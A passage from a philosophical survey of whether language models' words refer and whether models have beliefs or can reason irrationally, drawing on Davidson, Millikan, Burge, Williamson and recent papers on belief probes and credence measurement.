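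*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's argument for a different reason. It argues that training uses texts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and Ayer without caring what the books mean. According to the paper, ChatGPT's names do refer, but only because its designers built it to produce true sentences, just as a manufacturer builds a thermostat to display the true temperature. The paper relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence. The comparison with counting is also imperfect, because the person who counts doesn't go on to write new sentences with the words. But it does raise a difficulty for Koch, because a crude program that always picks the word most likely to follow the previous one also continues its training texts, and it is hard to believe that this program refers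 to Obama.

Grindrod can exclude the crude program, because he follows Millikan in holding that words have functions too. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell "Nero", the word's usefulness doesn't help explain the trail's shape. Grindrod argues that the usefulness of words does help explain a language model's output, because training made the model sensitive to the reasons people had for using each word. The crude program is too simple to be sensitive to those reasons.

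Grindrod also borrows Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal with the thing named and add to what people know about it, while consumers rely on that shared information. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans thought that speakers must also intend to take part in the practice of using a name, partly because this intention determines which of several people with the same name they mean. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests instead that how the conversation continues might determine who is meant.

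### Inferences that need not be good ones

Conceptual-role theories come closer to Davidson. On these theories, S means X because of the inferences that lead to S and those that follow from it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the example of the symbol AND, which means "and" only if it interacts in the right way with TRUE and FALSE. They apply the same idea to ordinary words. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, as long as you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, so the octopus lacks some of what people mean by "coconut" but may have the rest.

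The inferences don't have to be good. Michael Dummett's example was "Boche", an old insult for Germans. Someone who uses the word is ready to infer that a German is a Boche and that a Boche is cruel. Someone who reasoned better would not use the concept. Larger models are more inclined than smaller ones to let the content of a logic problem influence their reasoning, as people do, and Piantadosi and Hill mention this as one sign that models relate concepts as we do. With "and", however, the inferences that matter are valid. Someone who regularly accepted "A and B" while denying A would not mean what we mean by "and".

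So we need to know which inferences help to fix meaning. If they all do, a subject's mistakes become part of what she means. Suppose a boy adds 27 and 15 and gets 32 because he forgets to carry the 1. If this inference helped to fix what he means by "plus", 32 would be the right answer. This is the disjunction problem again, but it concerns mistaken inferences rather than confusing horses with cows.

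Christopher Peacocke proposed that the inferences that count are ones a thinker finds compelling without needing any further reason. For "plus" these might be instances of two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1

Every sum of whole numbers follows from these rules. A boy who accepts them but forgets to carry still means addition, and 32 is wrong by the rules he accepts. But most people who can add have never thought about the second rule, and a system might follow it for small numbers but not for large ones. We could instead let meaning depend on the inferences that best explain the rest of what the subject does with the word, and set aside slips with another explanation, such as tiredness. But that requires a view of how the subject works when nothing interferes, which is close to an appeal to normal conditions.

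Piantadosi and Hill think that a model can learn the right roles from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. But they hold that only the relations between a model's internal states show what it means, and that we can't infer this from its training data or task. Teleological theorists have to disagree, since they think history determines content. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* adapts one of Davidson's thought experiments to a language model whose exact duplicate comes into existence by accident. A pure conceptual-role theory implies that the duplicate's states mean whatever the original's do, while Millikan's theory implies that they mean nothing, because nothing ever selected them.

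### Whether function can replace reason

Apart from conceptual-role theories, none of these theories requires the subject to make any inferences, let alone good ones. They still need a standard by which a state can be wrong, and they mostly find it in a function or in normal conditions. Millikan's theory requires that the mechanisms used their states successfully at some time, and a defender of the rationality constraint might call this a hidden rationality requirement. But it applies to the subject's ancestors or its training, so the subject itself could now be hopeless. It also requires success rather than reasoning, and a frog can catch flies without reasoning about them. In 1983 Lewis moved slightly toward these theories by allowing that what a state does in others of Karl's kind can help settle what it is in Karl.

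Most of these theories work much better for horses, flies and Obama than for addition, because numbers don't cause anything. On Dretske's definition, no state can carry the information that 7 + 5 = 12, because its probability is 1 whatever the receiver knows. Fodor's test doesn't apply either, because sums don't cause states, so there is no causal connection between them for other connections to depend on.

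Structural correspondence looks more promising, since numbers have plenty of structure, but it doesn't by itself determine whether a device adds or multiplies. The user of a slide rule puts two lengths end to end and reads off the total. That total gives the sum of two numbers if the marks are evenly spaced, and the product if they are spaced logarithmically, because log(ab) = log a + log b. The lengths combine in the same way in both cases, so their structure fits both operations.

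Function can settle what a slide rule computes, because people make slide rules with logarithmic marks in order to multiply. A shop till likewise has the function of adding, since shopkeepers replace tills that give wrong totals. But shopkeepers ring up only a limited number of sums, and they would also have kept a till that followed a different rule but gave the same totals for those sums. Conceptual-role theories seem to handle addition best, because the two rules for "plus" cover every sum. They are also the theories that require someone who means addition to get some inferences right.

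A system might mean something by "plus" and still have no beliefs. A till can display 42 as the total of 27 and 15 without believing anything. Koch assumes that a model has no mental states at all, but still holds that its words refer to Obama. Chalmers pointed out that a state with a given content need not be a belief. To be one, it would have to affect what the system does and concludes in the way that beliefs do. A defender of the rationality constraint can accept any of these theories of content and still argue that affecting the system in this way requires some good reasoning.

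## What philosophers say about belief and rationality in language models

A language model's states may have content without being beliefs, and philosophers disagree about what else belief requires. Some attribute beliefs to models because doing so explains what the models write. Others ask whether the supposed beliefs cohere, or look for the right kind of state inside the network. So they also disagree about how badly something can reason and still have beliefs.

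### A new name for Robespierre

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald use the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are like libraries, which contain many true sentences but have no opinions. On this view, language models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

Unlike a library, a language model produces sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think a bibliotechnist can explain how these sentences have meaning. Suppose a program takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false and perhaps new, but it still means something, because its words inherit their meanings from the texts they came from and its structure comes from the original sentence. A program that printed words at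 random might also produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but only by chance, as the wind might blow sand into the shape of a sentence. Language models are more like the first program, because the text they write is intelligible only if the text they learned from was.

A newly invented name has no earlier meaning to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for him and describe him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had ever called him that. In their other example, a model draws a picture with typed characters and then names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

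According to Kripke, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a person could have supplied the intention here:

- The people who rated the model's answers in its later training might have supplied it. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task about as well.
- The engineers might have, as *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes for names in general. But suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if new names referred to anything only when the first team's model produced them.
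- The user might have, but a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- The reader might supply it afterwards. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak before wet weather with a sound like "rain". An English speaker could learn about the weather from a frog like this, and it still wouldn't have said "rain".

There would be no puzzle if the model itself had the intention, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

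Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from a similar premise in *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless* (2025) and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a model's output has literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have, so its output has no literal meaning. They reject Koch's suggestion that continuing other people's use of words could replace these intentions, but they accept that readers can learn things from the output.

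If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that prints "9.11 is larger than 9.9" has not said anything false, and only a reader who trusts the sentence makes a mistake. This is hard to accept. Lederman and Mahowald point out that if a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy has the same meaning as the page, although nobody meant to copy it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that whoever wrote the page had intentions, but the people who wrote the model's training texts had intentions too.

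One could also hold that a model's ordinary sentences have meaning and deny only that its new names refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view, and it weakens their argument considerably. We recognise Robespierre from the Committee and the execution, and we would recognise him just as easily if the name were left blank. So the name seems rather weak evidence that the model intended anything.

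### Belief as an explanation

Lederman and Mahowald's broader case relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour well. They say that a good explanation is easy to use and makes accurate predictions in many different circumstances. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to use, but it predicts nothing unless we can tell independently when an apple wants to fall.

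Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history. It will probably also say that Lu reads French and holds office hours. We can predict this by assuming that the model believes what we told it, whereas nobody could work it out by hand from the network's weights. Attributing beliefs can help even when the model makes something up. If it says without any evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it kept contradicting itself about Lu, it would no longer be useful to assume that it had beliefs about Lu. If it did this on every topic, interpretationists would say that it had no beliefs at all.

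This account requires a model to make some inferences, such as the one from Harvard to Cambridge, but it is less clear that the inferences must be good. A model that reliably committed the same fallacy would be nearly as easy to predict as one that reasoned well, because we would only have to remember the fallacy. The account requires the model's behaviour to follow a pattern, which is a weaker requirement than rationality.

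A sceptic can offer the rival hypothesis that the model writes what someone who believed these things about Lu would write. This hypothesis also predicts the office in Cambridge and is almost as easy to use. Interpretationists will probably reply that there is nothing more to being a believer than always behaving like one. But language models don't always write as the same believer, so this reply is incomplete until we know whose beliefs these are supposed to be.

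### Mistakes and minds

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the boldest attribution, arguing that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, though perhaps one with some concepts that no human has. They start from what anyone can observe, that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when we ask it for the capital of France. They then reason, for example, that something that reliably answers questions about a topic knows about that topic, and that it believes whatever it knows. They also argue that answering is an action, and that actions come from intentions and goals.

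They treat this behaviour as evidence of a mind, just as finding Jones over a corpse with a knife in his hand is evidence that he is the murderer. They don't claim that having a mind *consists* in behaving this way. Imagining a mindless system that behaves the same way therefore shows only that the evidence could mislead us, which we already knew.

Language models also make strange mistakes, and many researchers infer from these that the models never understood anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that people make strange mistakes too. In one experiment, GPT-4 learned facts such as "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". It then correctly answered 79 percent of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33 percent of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer?" A person interested in Tom Cruise might also remember the fact only when someone mentions him. And any minimum standard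 for having a mind must be low enough for an eight-year-old to meet.

Cappelen and Dever suggest psychological explanations for some errors that seem too wild for this reply. When asked about crossing the English Channel on foot, ChatGPT described a man who had done so at low tide. The question presupposes that someone has walked across, so it has no straight answer, and a system with a strong urge to do as it is told may invent one. They explain another failure in a similar way. In an old puzzle, a farmer must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. ChatGPT gave the usual complicated solution even when the boat was big enough for everything, like a student who answers the question he expected. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume that it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat.

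Errors in easy cases are the most troubling for attributing concepts. Someone who adds 3477 and 2508 and gets 5975 has made a slip, but if he says that 1 + 1 is 3, we may doubt that he can add. Cappelen and Dever answer that what counts as an easy case depends on what conditions are normal for the system. People see the inside of a hollow mask as a face that sticks out, because human vision developed in a world where most objects bulge outward, but we don't conclude that they can't see. A model's training may likewise determine which conditions are normal for it, and these may differ from ours.

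This is a reasonable suggestion, but anyone can use it to excuse any failure, much as a follower of Davidson can call any error local. To make it testable, we would have to predict, from what we know of the training, which sums should be easy for the model.

The comparison with the mask also counts against Cappelen and Dever's own starting point, which is to trust our observations because people are so good at telling what has a mind. Almost nobody, for example, has ever thought that a pavement has beliefs. But people developed this skill when only other people could hold a conversation. People may misjudge a system that has learned from human writing to produce similar text, just as they misperceive the hollow mask. Cappelen and Dever are aware of a version of this worry, on which we really detect people and rely on people having minds. The worry doesn't show that ChatGPT has no beliefs,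 but it makes our impression that it has them much weaker evidence.

### Belief in a lean sense

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) think we may attribute mental states to language models until we find a good reason not to. They examine two kinds of reason not to do so.

One objection is that a model's successes are fragile. If a student does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that he has memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such failures can count against an ability, but only if nothing else explains them better. For example, language models used to have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the pieces "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake may come from how the word is presented to it rather than from an inability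 to count. People also make mistakes by answering too quickly when a question sounds familiar. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's.

The other kind of reason is about how models work, for instance that a model is only predicting the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this is true of anything a model could write, so it doesn't help us predict what the model will write. We also don't stop attributing beliefs to people when we learn that neurons cause their behaviour.

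Yet they do accept an explanation of this kind for a model's reports of conscious experience. The training text is full of such reports, which seems enough to explain why the model produces them. It is also full of sentences that express beliefs, so they need to explain why belief is different. They answer that belief can be quite undemanding. On an account they take from Fodor, believing something means having an internal state with that content that plays the causal role we associate with belief. Such a state could be part of how the model predicts text, so explaining its output by belief wouldn't compete with explaining it by text prediction.

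They also consider the objection that this makes their view trivial. If "belief" just means whatever meets these lean conditions, then a system that meets them has beliefs by definition. They reply that the conditions pick out a real kind of mental state, even if human beliefs involve more. If this is right, talking to a model can't settle whether it has beliefs, because we would still need to know whether it has a state that plays the role. Part of the role is to combine with other beliefs to produce further ones, so even the lean account requires some ability to draw conclusions, though it doesn't say how much.

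### Which models ought to be coherent

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) find that whether a language model can be irrational depends on how developers trained it. Depending on that training, the model resembles either a person, who is irrational if their beliefs contradict each other, or a toaster, which isn't the kind of thing that could be rational or irrational.

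They start from the idea that a false belief is defective just because it is false. Other representations can be false without being defective, as when you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. Like Iwan Williams, they think that the first stage of training gives a model only the task of matching text, and that later training can add the task of being truthful. After the first stage, a false picture of the world that helps the model match text isn't defective, so it isn't a belief. And since the training text contradicts itself, the model has no obligation to be consistent. Once the model is supposed to be truthful, at least one of two contradictory states must be defective. A network could therefore give the same contradictory answers before and after the later training and be irrational only afterwards.

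Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make a point that counts against this argument. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, but we keep track of the truth in many areas because it is useful. A model might likewise keep track of the truth because it is useful for predicting text. If Hofweber and colleagues say that the model's states still aren't beliefs because truth was only a means, they need to explain why our own states are beliefs. They could say that something that began as a means can come to have its own standard of correctness, but then the first stage of training might be enough to produce beliefs.

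### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

To ask whether a model's degrees of belief are coherent, we need a way to measure them. Hofweber and colleagues propose the Minimal Assent Connection, which uses the probabilities that the network gives to possible answers. For a statement p, ask the model "Is it the case that p?" Let as(p) be the total probability of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed", and let ds(p) be the total probability of all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence in p, meaning how strongly it believes p, is then

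cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

The division removes answers that neither assent nor dissent, such as a refusal to discuss the subject. Suppose we ask a model about Lisbon and get these results:

| Statement | Assent | Dissent | Anything else | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon is west of Madrid | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Lisbon is not west of Madrid | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The model's credences, 0.75 that Lisbon is west of Madrid and 0.5 that it isn't, add up to 1.25, but by the rules of probability they should add up to 1. James Joyce, a philosopher of probability, argued that this is a fault in anyone who aims at the truth. One way to score a credence is to square its distance from the truth, counting 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower totals are better. If Lisbon is west of Madrid, the model scores 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125, and if it isn't, the model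 scores 0.75² + 0.5² = 0.8125. Credences of 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to 1, would score about 0.281 and 0.781, so they are closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce proved that for any set of credences that breaks the rules of probability, there is a set that follows them and is closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

A model can be incoherent under this definition, because we ask it about a statement and its negation separately. If we asked only about the statement and assumed that the credence in its negation was 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, every model would pass this test.

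But the numbers may not measure belief. Later training may have made the model lean towards "yes" whatever we ask. This could account for the extra 0.25 even if the model's beliefs about Lisbon are coherent. Keeling and Street's doubts about inferring confidence from token probabilities apply here too. Hofweber and colleagues say that they measure only "revealed belief" and that the method would fail with a model that lies. A habit of agreeing seems to cause the same problem, even in a model that doesn't lie.

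They also hold that models are not yet required to revise their credences properly, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive anything. This seems hasty, because people get evidence from what others tell them, and a user can tell a model in a prompt that Lu has moved to Yale.

### When a test for belief presupposes coherence

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour is a good enough guide to what a model believes. We can measure how confident a person is by offering her bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not want them. They propose looking for an internal state that marks statements as true or false, and they give four criteria for treating it as a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

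- Accuracy: on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the state should mostly mark truths as true.
- Coherence: what it marks as true should be roughly consistent, should not change when we rephrase a sentence, and should extend to compound sentences.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in deciding what to write.

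Accuracy isn't enough by itself. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had picked out true sentences with over 80 percent accuracy, and found that they weren't detecting truth. None of the original test sentences contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even if they trained the probes on some negated sentences.

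Coherence isn't enough either, because many properties are as coherent as truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of being believed by most Westerners. Another group had trained probes to give coherent readings without labels showing which sentences were true, and they found that these probes were fragile too.

A search for coherent states may also assume the coherence it is supposed to test. Suppose a model is so confused about decimals that it believes to degree 0.8 that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and to degree 0.7 that 9.9 is larger than 9.11. One probe measures both degrees correctly. Another detects only whether the first numeral in the sentence has more digits than the second, and it gives 0.8 and 0.2. If we choose the more coherent probe, we will choose the second and wrongly conclude that the model's beliefs about decimals are consistent. This method could never reveal the confusion,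 because it counts any incoherent reading as a measurement error.

Davidson might not object, since he thought that states which fail to cohere aren't beliefs at all, and Herrmann and Levinstein give their coherence criterion a similar role. But if we count only coherent states as beliefs, we can't cite their coherence as evidence that the model reasons well. The criterion of uniformity partly solves this problem. We could choose the probe on a subject where the model does well, such as capital cities, and then apply it unchanged to decimals. Contradictory readings would then be evidence that the model's states conflict, unless the probe doesn't work for numbers. To check whether it does, we could alter the state it reads and see whether the model's answers about decimals change to match.

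### Looking inside

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein separate two questions that such experiments tend to conflate: whether a model has internal representations of the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them. They argue that language models meet the main conditions that theories of representation set, but they find the evidence about action inconclusive. A model could have representations that don't guide its actions, just as a map in a drawer represents a town's streets without guiding anyone. To show that a model has beliefs as well as representations, we would want to find that it pursues the same goals in the same way when we reword its task.

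Chalmers wants to go further and work out a system's attitudes from the facts about its computation, as Lewis's interpreter works out a person's attitudes from the physical facts about that person. One version of this project, which he calls "thought logging", would keep a running record of what the system believes, wants and supposes.

Friedman and Duede object that methods for reading a model's internal states need grounding in behaviour. The Lisbon example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever the model processes a true sentence. The pattern could mark the sentence as true, or as one the user would like to hear. We can only find out which by checking what the model does when the pattern is present, absent or altered.

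The internal evidence is still useful. People first calibrated thermometers against things they could already recognise, such as boiling water and melting ice, and then trusted the thermometers over their own sense of warmth. Similarly, a probe calibrated on a model's ordinary behaviour could show that one answer didn't express what the model believed. But it couldn't show that nearly all of the model's behaviour was misleading, because we would then have no reason to trust the calibration.

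Chalmers has since proposed a way to postpone some of these disputes. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he says a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief. Interpretationists will say a quasi-belief is a belief, while others will say it is one only if the right kind of state, or perhaps consciousness, underlies it. Both sides can agree that a model quasi-believes that Paris is in France.

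The term "quasi-belief" doesn't remove the rationality constraint, however. We can't interpret behaviour as expressing beliefs unless it makes some sense, so a system must meet a modest version of the constraint to have quasi-beliefs. This leaves open whether a system that fails to meet it could still have real beliefs.

### What anthropologists argued about

Browning and Theunissen (2026) draw on a debate in the social sciences about how to understand cultures whose beliefs look irrational to outsiders. The best-known case comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s. The Azande believed that a man inherits witchcraft from his father, and that examining his body after death can show whether he had it. One positive result therefore seems to imply that all his male relatives in the same line are witches. The Azande could see the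 argument but didn't accept the conclusion.

The philosopher Peter Winch thought that an outsider who presses this contradiction has misunderstood the Azande, who weren't trying to build a scientific theory. Others thought some beliefs really are irrational and that we should explain them by their causes, such as the need to keep the peace among relatives. Browning and Theunissen defend a pluralism on which the best explanation of what a system does gives its reasons in some cases and is non-rational in others.

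An example from Grzankowski and colleagues shows how this might work for a model. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who sees his injured son says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. Perhaps they took this for a typing error and answered the riddle they thought the user meant, which would be sensible. Or perhaps the familiar wording triggered the familiar answer. If a model gets the altered riddle right once we completely reword it, the second explanation looks better. If it mentions the supposed error when we ask about the surgeon, this is some evidence for the first, though models can also make up reasons afterwards.

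We can explain one of a model's answers non-rationally and still attribute beliefs to the model. Lederman and Mahowald note that we don't explain people's shivers or slips of the tongue by what they believe, but we still think they have beliefs. Attributing beliefs to a model becomes a problem only if we need non-rational explanations for nearly everything it does.

### Who is being interpreted

All of these arguments are about what "the model" believes, but that phrase may mean the network, which can continue almost any kind of text, or the helpful assistant that later training produces, or a character that the assistant plays at a user's request. Chalmers also distinguishes the network from something that exists only for the length of a conversation.

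The choice can decide whether there is an inconsistency at all. Suppose we use the Minimal Assent Connection to measure credences about an old medical treatment, first with no introduction and then after telling the model that it is a doctor in 1750:

| Statement | No introduction | Doctor in 1750 |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding a patient cures fever | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Bleeding a patient does not cure fever | 0.97 | 0.06 |

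If all four numbers are the network's degrees of belief, the network is nearly certain both that bleeding cures fever and that it doesn't. But if the first column gives the assistant's degrees of belief and the second gives the doctor's, each of them is coherent and they disagree with each other.

The same move may help with a base model, which will continue an astrology column as readily as an astronomy textbook. Hofweber and colleagues would say that the model has no beliefs, so it can't have contradictory ones. One could also say that it imitates two authors who are each consistent. For a model that has been trained further, they point out that an inconsistency is hard to diagnose, because the model may be falling short of the standard of truth or correctly matching a body of text that contradicts itself.

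It isn't obvious that a character played by a language model can have beliefs. Sherlock Holmes has none, because he is only words in a book. But a model playing a doctor of 1750 can answer questions that nobody has thought of yet, and we can predict the answers by assuming that the doctor believes in bloodletting. That may be enough for an interpretationist to say that the doctor has beliefs. Someone who thinks a belief must be an internal state with the right causal role would want to know whether the network represents the doctor's opinions as true or only as the doctor's, since a novelist can write a convincing quack without believing in his cures.

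It is also too easy to remove a contradiction by attributing its two halves to different characters. We could do this whenever a model contradicts itself, just as we can always invent a relation that makes a list of wrong answers correct. We should posit a second character only when something other than the contradiction supports it, for example if the user asked for a role, or if other opinions change at the same time. If the assistant says in one sentence that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and denies it in the next, with nothing in between to suggest a new role, we should attribute both claims to the assistant.

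We need to know whose error we have found before we can decide what kind of error it is. Suppose a teacher asks a model to play a boy who forgets to carry, and the model says that 27 and 15 make 32. The boy has made a mistake, but the assistant has done what the teacher asked, and the network may have had to compute 42 to arrive at 32.

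## Error as misunderstanding of a shared concept

A boy who says that 27 plus 15 is 32 is wrong only if he means addition by "plus", and we can't tell from his answer whether he does. But he learned the word from people who mean addition by it, and he will probably change his answer when his teacher corrects him. Tyler Burge argued in *Individualism and the mental* (1979) that someone can have a concept he partly misunderstands, in part because of facts like these.

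### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge describes a patient who has had arthritis for years. The patient believes many true things about it, such as that stiff joints are a symptom and that arthritis is better than liver cancer. He tells his doctor he is afraid that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor says this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

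We would naturally say that the patient believed he had arthritis in his thigh and was mistaken. An objector could say instead that the patient had his own, wider concept, and that his belief was true until the doctor persuaded him to use the word differently. But the patient changed his mind about his thigh. If he had only changed how he used the word, he would have had no reason to doubt that he had the condition, and he might have asked for its proper name.

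Burge then imagines the same patient in another community. His body, his sensations and the words he hears and says are exactly the same as in the first case, up to the moment he tells the doctor about his fear. But in this community, "arthritis", as doctors use it and dictionaries define it, also covers various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

In this second community, the word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and the patient has no other word for it, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which is true. Since he is the same inside in both communities, Burge concludes that the content of his beliefs depends partly on the people around him.

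The argument relies on the patient's membership in a community with a settled use of the word, and on his readiness to let that use correct him. This readiness makes the community's use the standard for his own. It can't determine the concept by itself, because he is equally ready in both communities and their standards differ. Nobody has to correct him. Burge remarks that the patient could have dropped dead as soon as he had spoken, and he would still have had a false belief about arthritis. But if he had told the doctor that he didn't care what other people called arthritis and would go on using the word for any pain of that kind, we would have much less reason to interpret his word by the community's standard.

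Wikforss points out in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* that Burge also put limits on deference. Burge appeals to the principle of charity to argue that if a man sincerely says he drinks orangutans for breakfast, we should take him to mean orange juice. In a similar example from Davidson, we may take someone at his word when he says there is a hippopotamus in his refrigerator, but not once he adds that it is round and wrinkled and makes delicious juice.

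Burge's theory still includes a version of the rationality constraint. We can attribute a false belief about arthritis to the patient because most of what he says about arthritis makes sense.

### Experts who reject the obvious

Burge held that the patient understood arthritis incompletely. This raises the question of whether some mistakes about a concept would show that a person doesn't have it. Paul Boghossian and Christopher Peacocke have argued that having a concept requires accepting certain inferences. As McCullagh explains in *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, Boghossian applied this even to Dummett's example of the insult "Boche", holding that people have the concept if and only if they are willing to reason from "German" to "Boche" and from "Boche" to "cruel". Peacocke's rules for "plus" impose a similar requirement, but he distinguishes full mastery of a concept from the weaker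 condition for attributing it to someone. He can therefore agree that Burge's patient has beliefs about arthritis without having fully mastered the concept.

The view is attractive partly because it might explain how we know some things without evidence. If nobody could understand "Every vixen is a female fox" without accepting it, then perhaps understanding the sentence is enough to know that it is true. Boghossian hoped to explain in a similar way why we are entitled to use modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "If A, then B" and A. It is hard to justify this rule by argument, since the argument would probably have to use it.

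In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson argued against the view with examples of people who understand a sentence but don't accept it. Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and he also believes that there are no vixens, so he doesn't accept even "Every vixen is a vixen". Stephen doesn't accept it either, because he thinks that "vixen" is a vague word and that sentences containing vague words can be neither true nor false. Both men seem to understand the sentence despite their unusual theories.

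Williamson also used a real case. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published an apparent counterexample to modus ponens, based on the American presidential election of 1980. Polls had shown the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Someone who had seen the polls could accept both of these claims:

- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
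- A Republican will win.

Modus ponens implies that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But that seems wrong, because if Reagan doesn't win, Carter almost certainly will. McGee concluded that modus ponens can fail when the "then" part of a conditional contains another "if". Many philosophers disagree with him, but he is an expert on conditionals, and it would be odd to say that he doesn't know what "if" means.

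Williamson argues that someone can be unorthodox at one point and make up for it by being orthodox at many others. If so, no single sentence can be used to test whether a person understands a word. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls his argument "devastating" against strict links, on which a person understands if and only if she assents to a particular sentence, and that seems right. The argument also challenges Ludwig's claim that people must recognise the simplest inferences that depend on a concept, since it is hard to think of a simpler truth than the one Peter doubts.

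### How much of the link survives

Boghossian could weaken his requirement. McGee accepts modus ponens for conditionals that don't contain other conditionals, so perhaps having the concept *if* requires accepting only this narrower rule. But another expert might hold a theory that conflicts with the narrower rule, and it is hard to see how to choose a rule that no expert's theory could conflict with.

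One could also say that Peter is still disposed to accept "Every vixen is a vixen", but that his theory stops him from doing so. Williamson denies that any such disposition remains, and Wikforss thinks it is ad hoc to suppose one without evidence. But if Peter tended to agree with the sentence when he was in a hurry and then correct himself, that would be some evidence that he still had the disposition.

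Williamson pointed out that he fully understands what racists mean by "Boche", although he won't make either of the inferences that Boghossian requires. McCullagh replies by distinguishing between using a concept to describe the world and using it to report what someone says or thinks. A person who rejects the insult never judges that Klaus is a Boche, but can judge that John thinks so. The inferences may therefore be necessary only for describing people as Boches. This reply works well for insults like "Boche", but it doesn't help with Peter or McGee, who constantly use "every" and "if" to describe the world.

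Wikforss argues that a speaker needs a reasonable set of beliefs involving a word to mean what others mean by it, though no single belief is essential. She notices that Williamson always provides a story that makes the odd belief intelligible, such as Peter's theory about "every". Suppose instead that someone denies that vixens are female foxes, with no reason and no strange theory. Williamson thinks that even this speaker could be competent, and that background agreement only makes conversation easier. Wikforss finds this very hard to believe.

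Wikforss's criticism of Williamson's alternative is also persuasive. He holds that the practice of the whole community determines what its words mean, and that people fail to understand a word if they don't interact enough with that practice. But using the same sounds doesn't put two people in the same linguistic community, since they might mean different things by them. We need a way to tell when a speaker has departed so far from the others that she no longer shares their meaning. Wikforss expects this to involve something like the principle of charity.

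If she is right, the boy could get any given sum wrong and still mean addition by "plus". But he couldn't get nearly all sums wrong and still mean addition unless something else made his answers intelligible.

### The smaller digit from the larger

Children's mistakes in subtraction can often be understood this way. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described subtraction as a network of small procedures, such as finding the difference in one column or borrowing from the next. They could replace one of these with a faulty version, which they called a bug, and have a computer work out the answers a child with that bug would give. They used the method to diagnose about 1,300 schoolchildren from their answers to some 20,000 problems.

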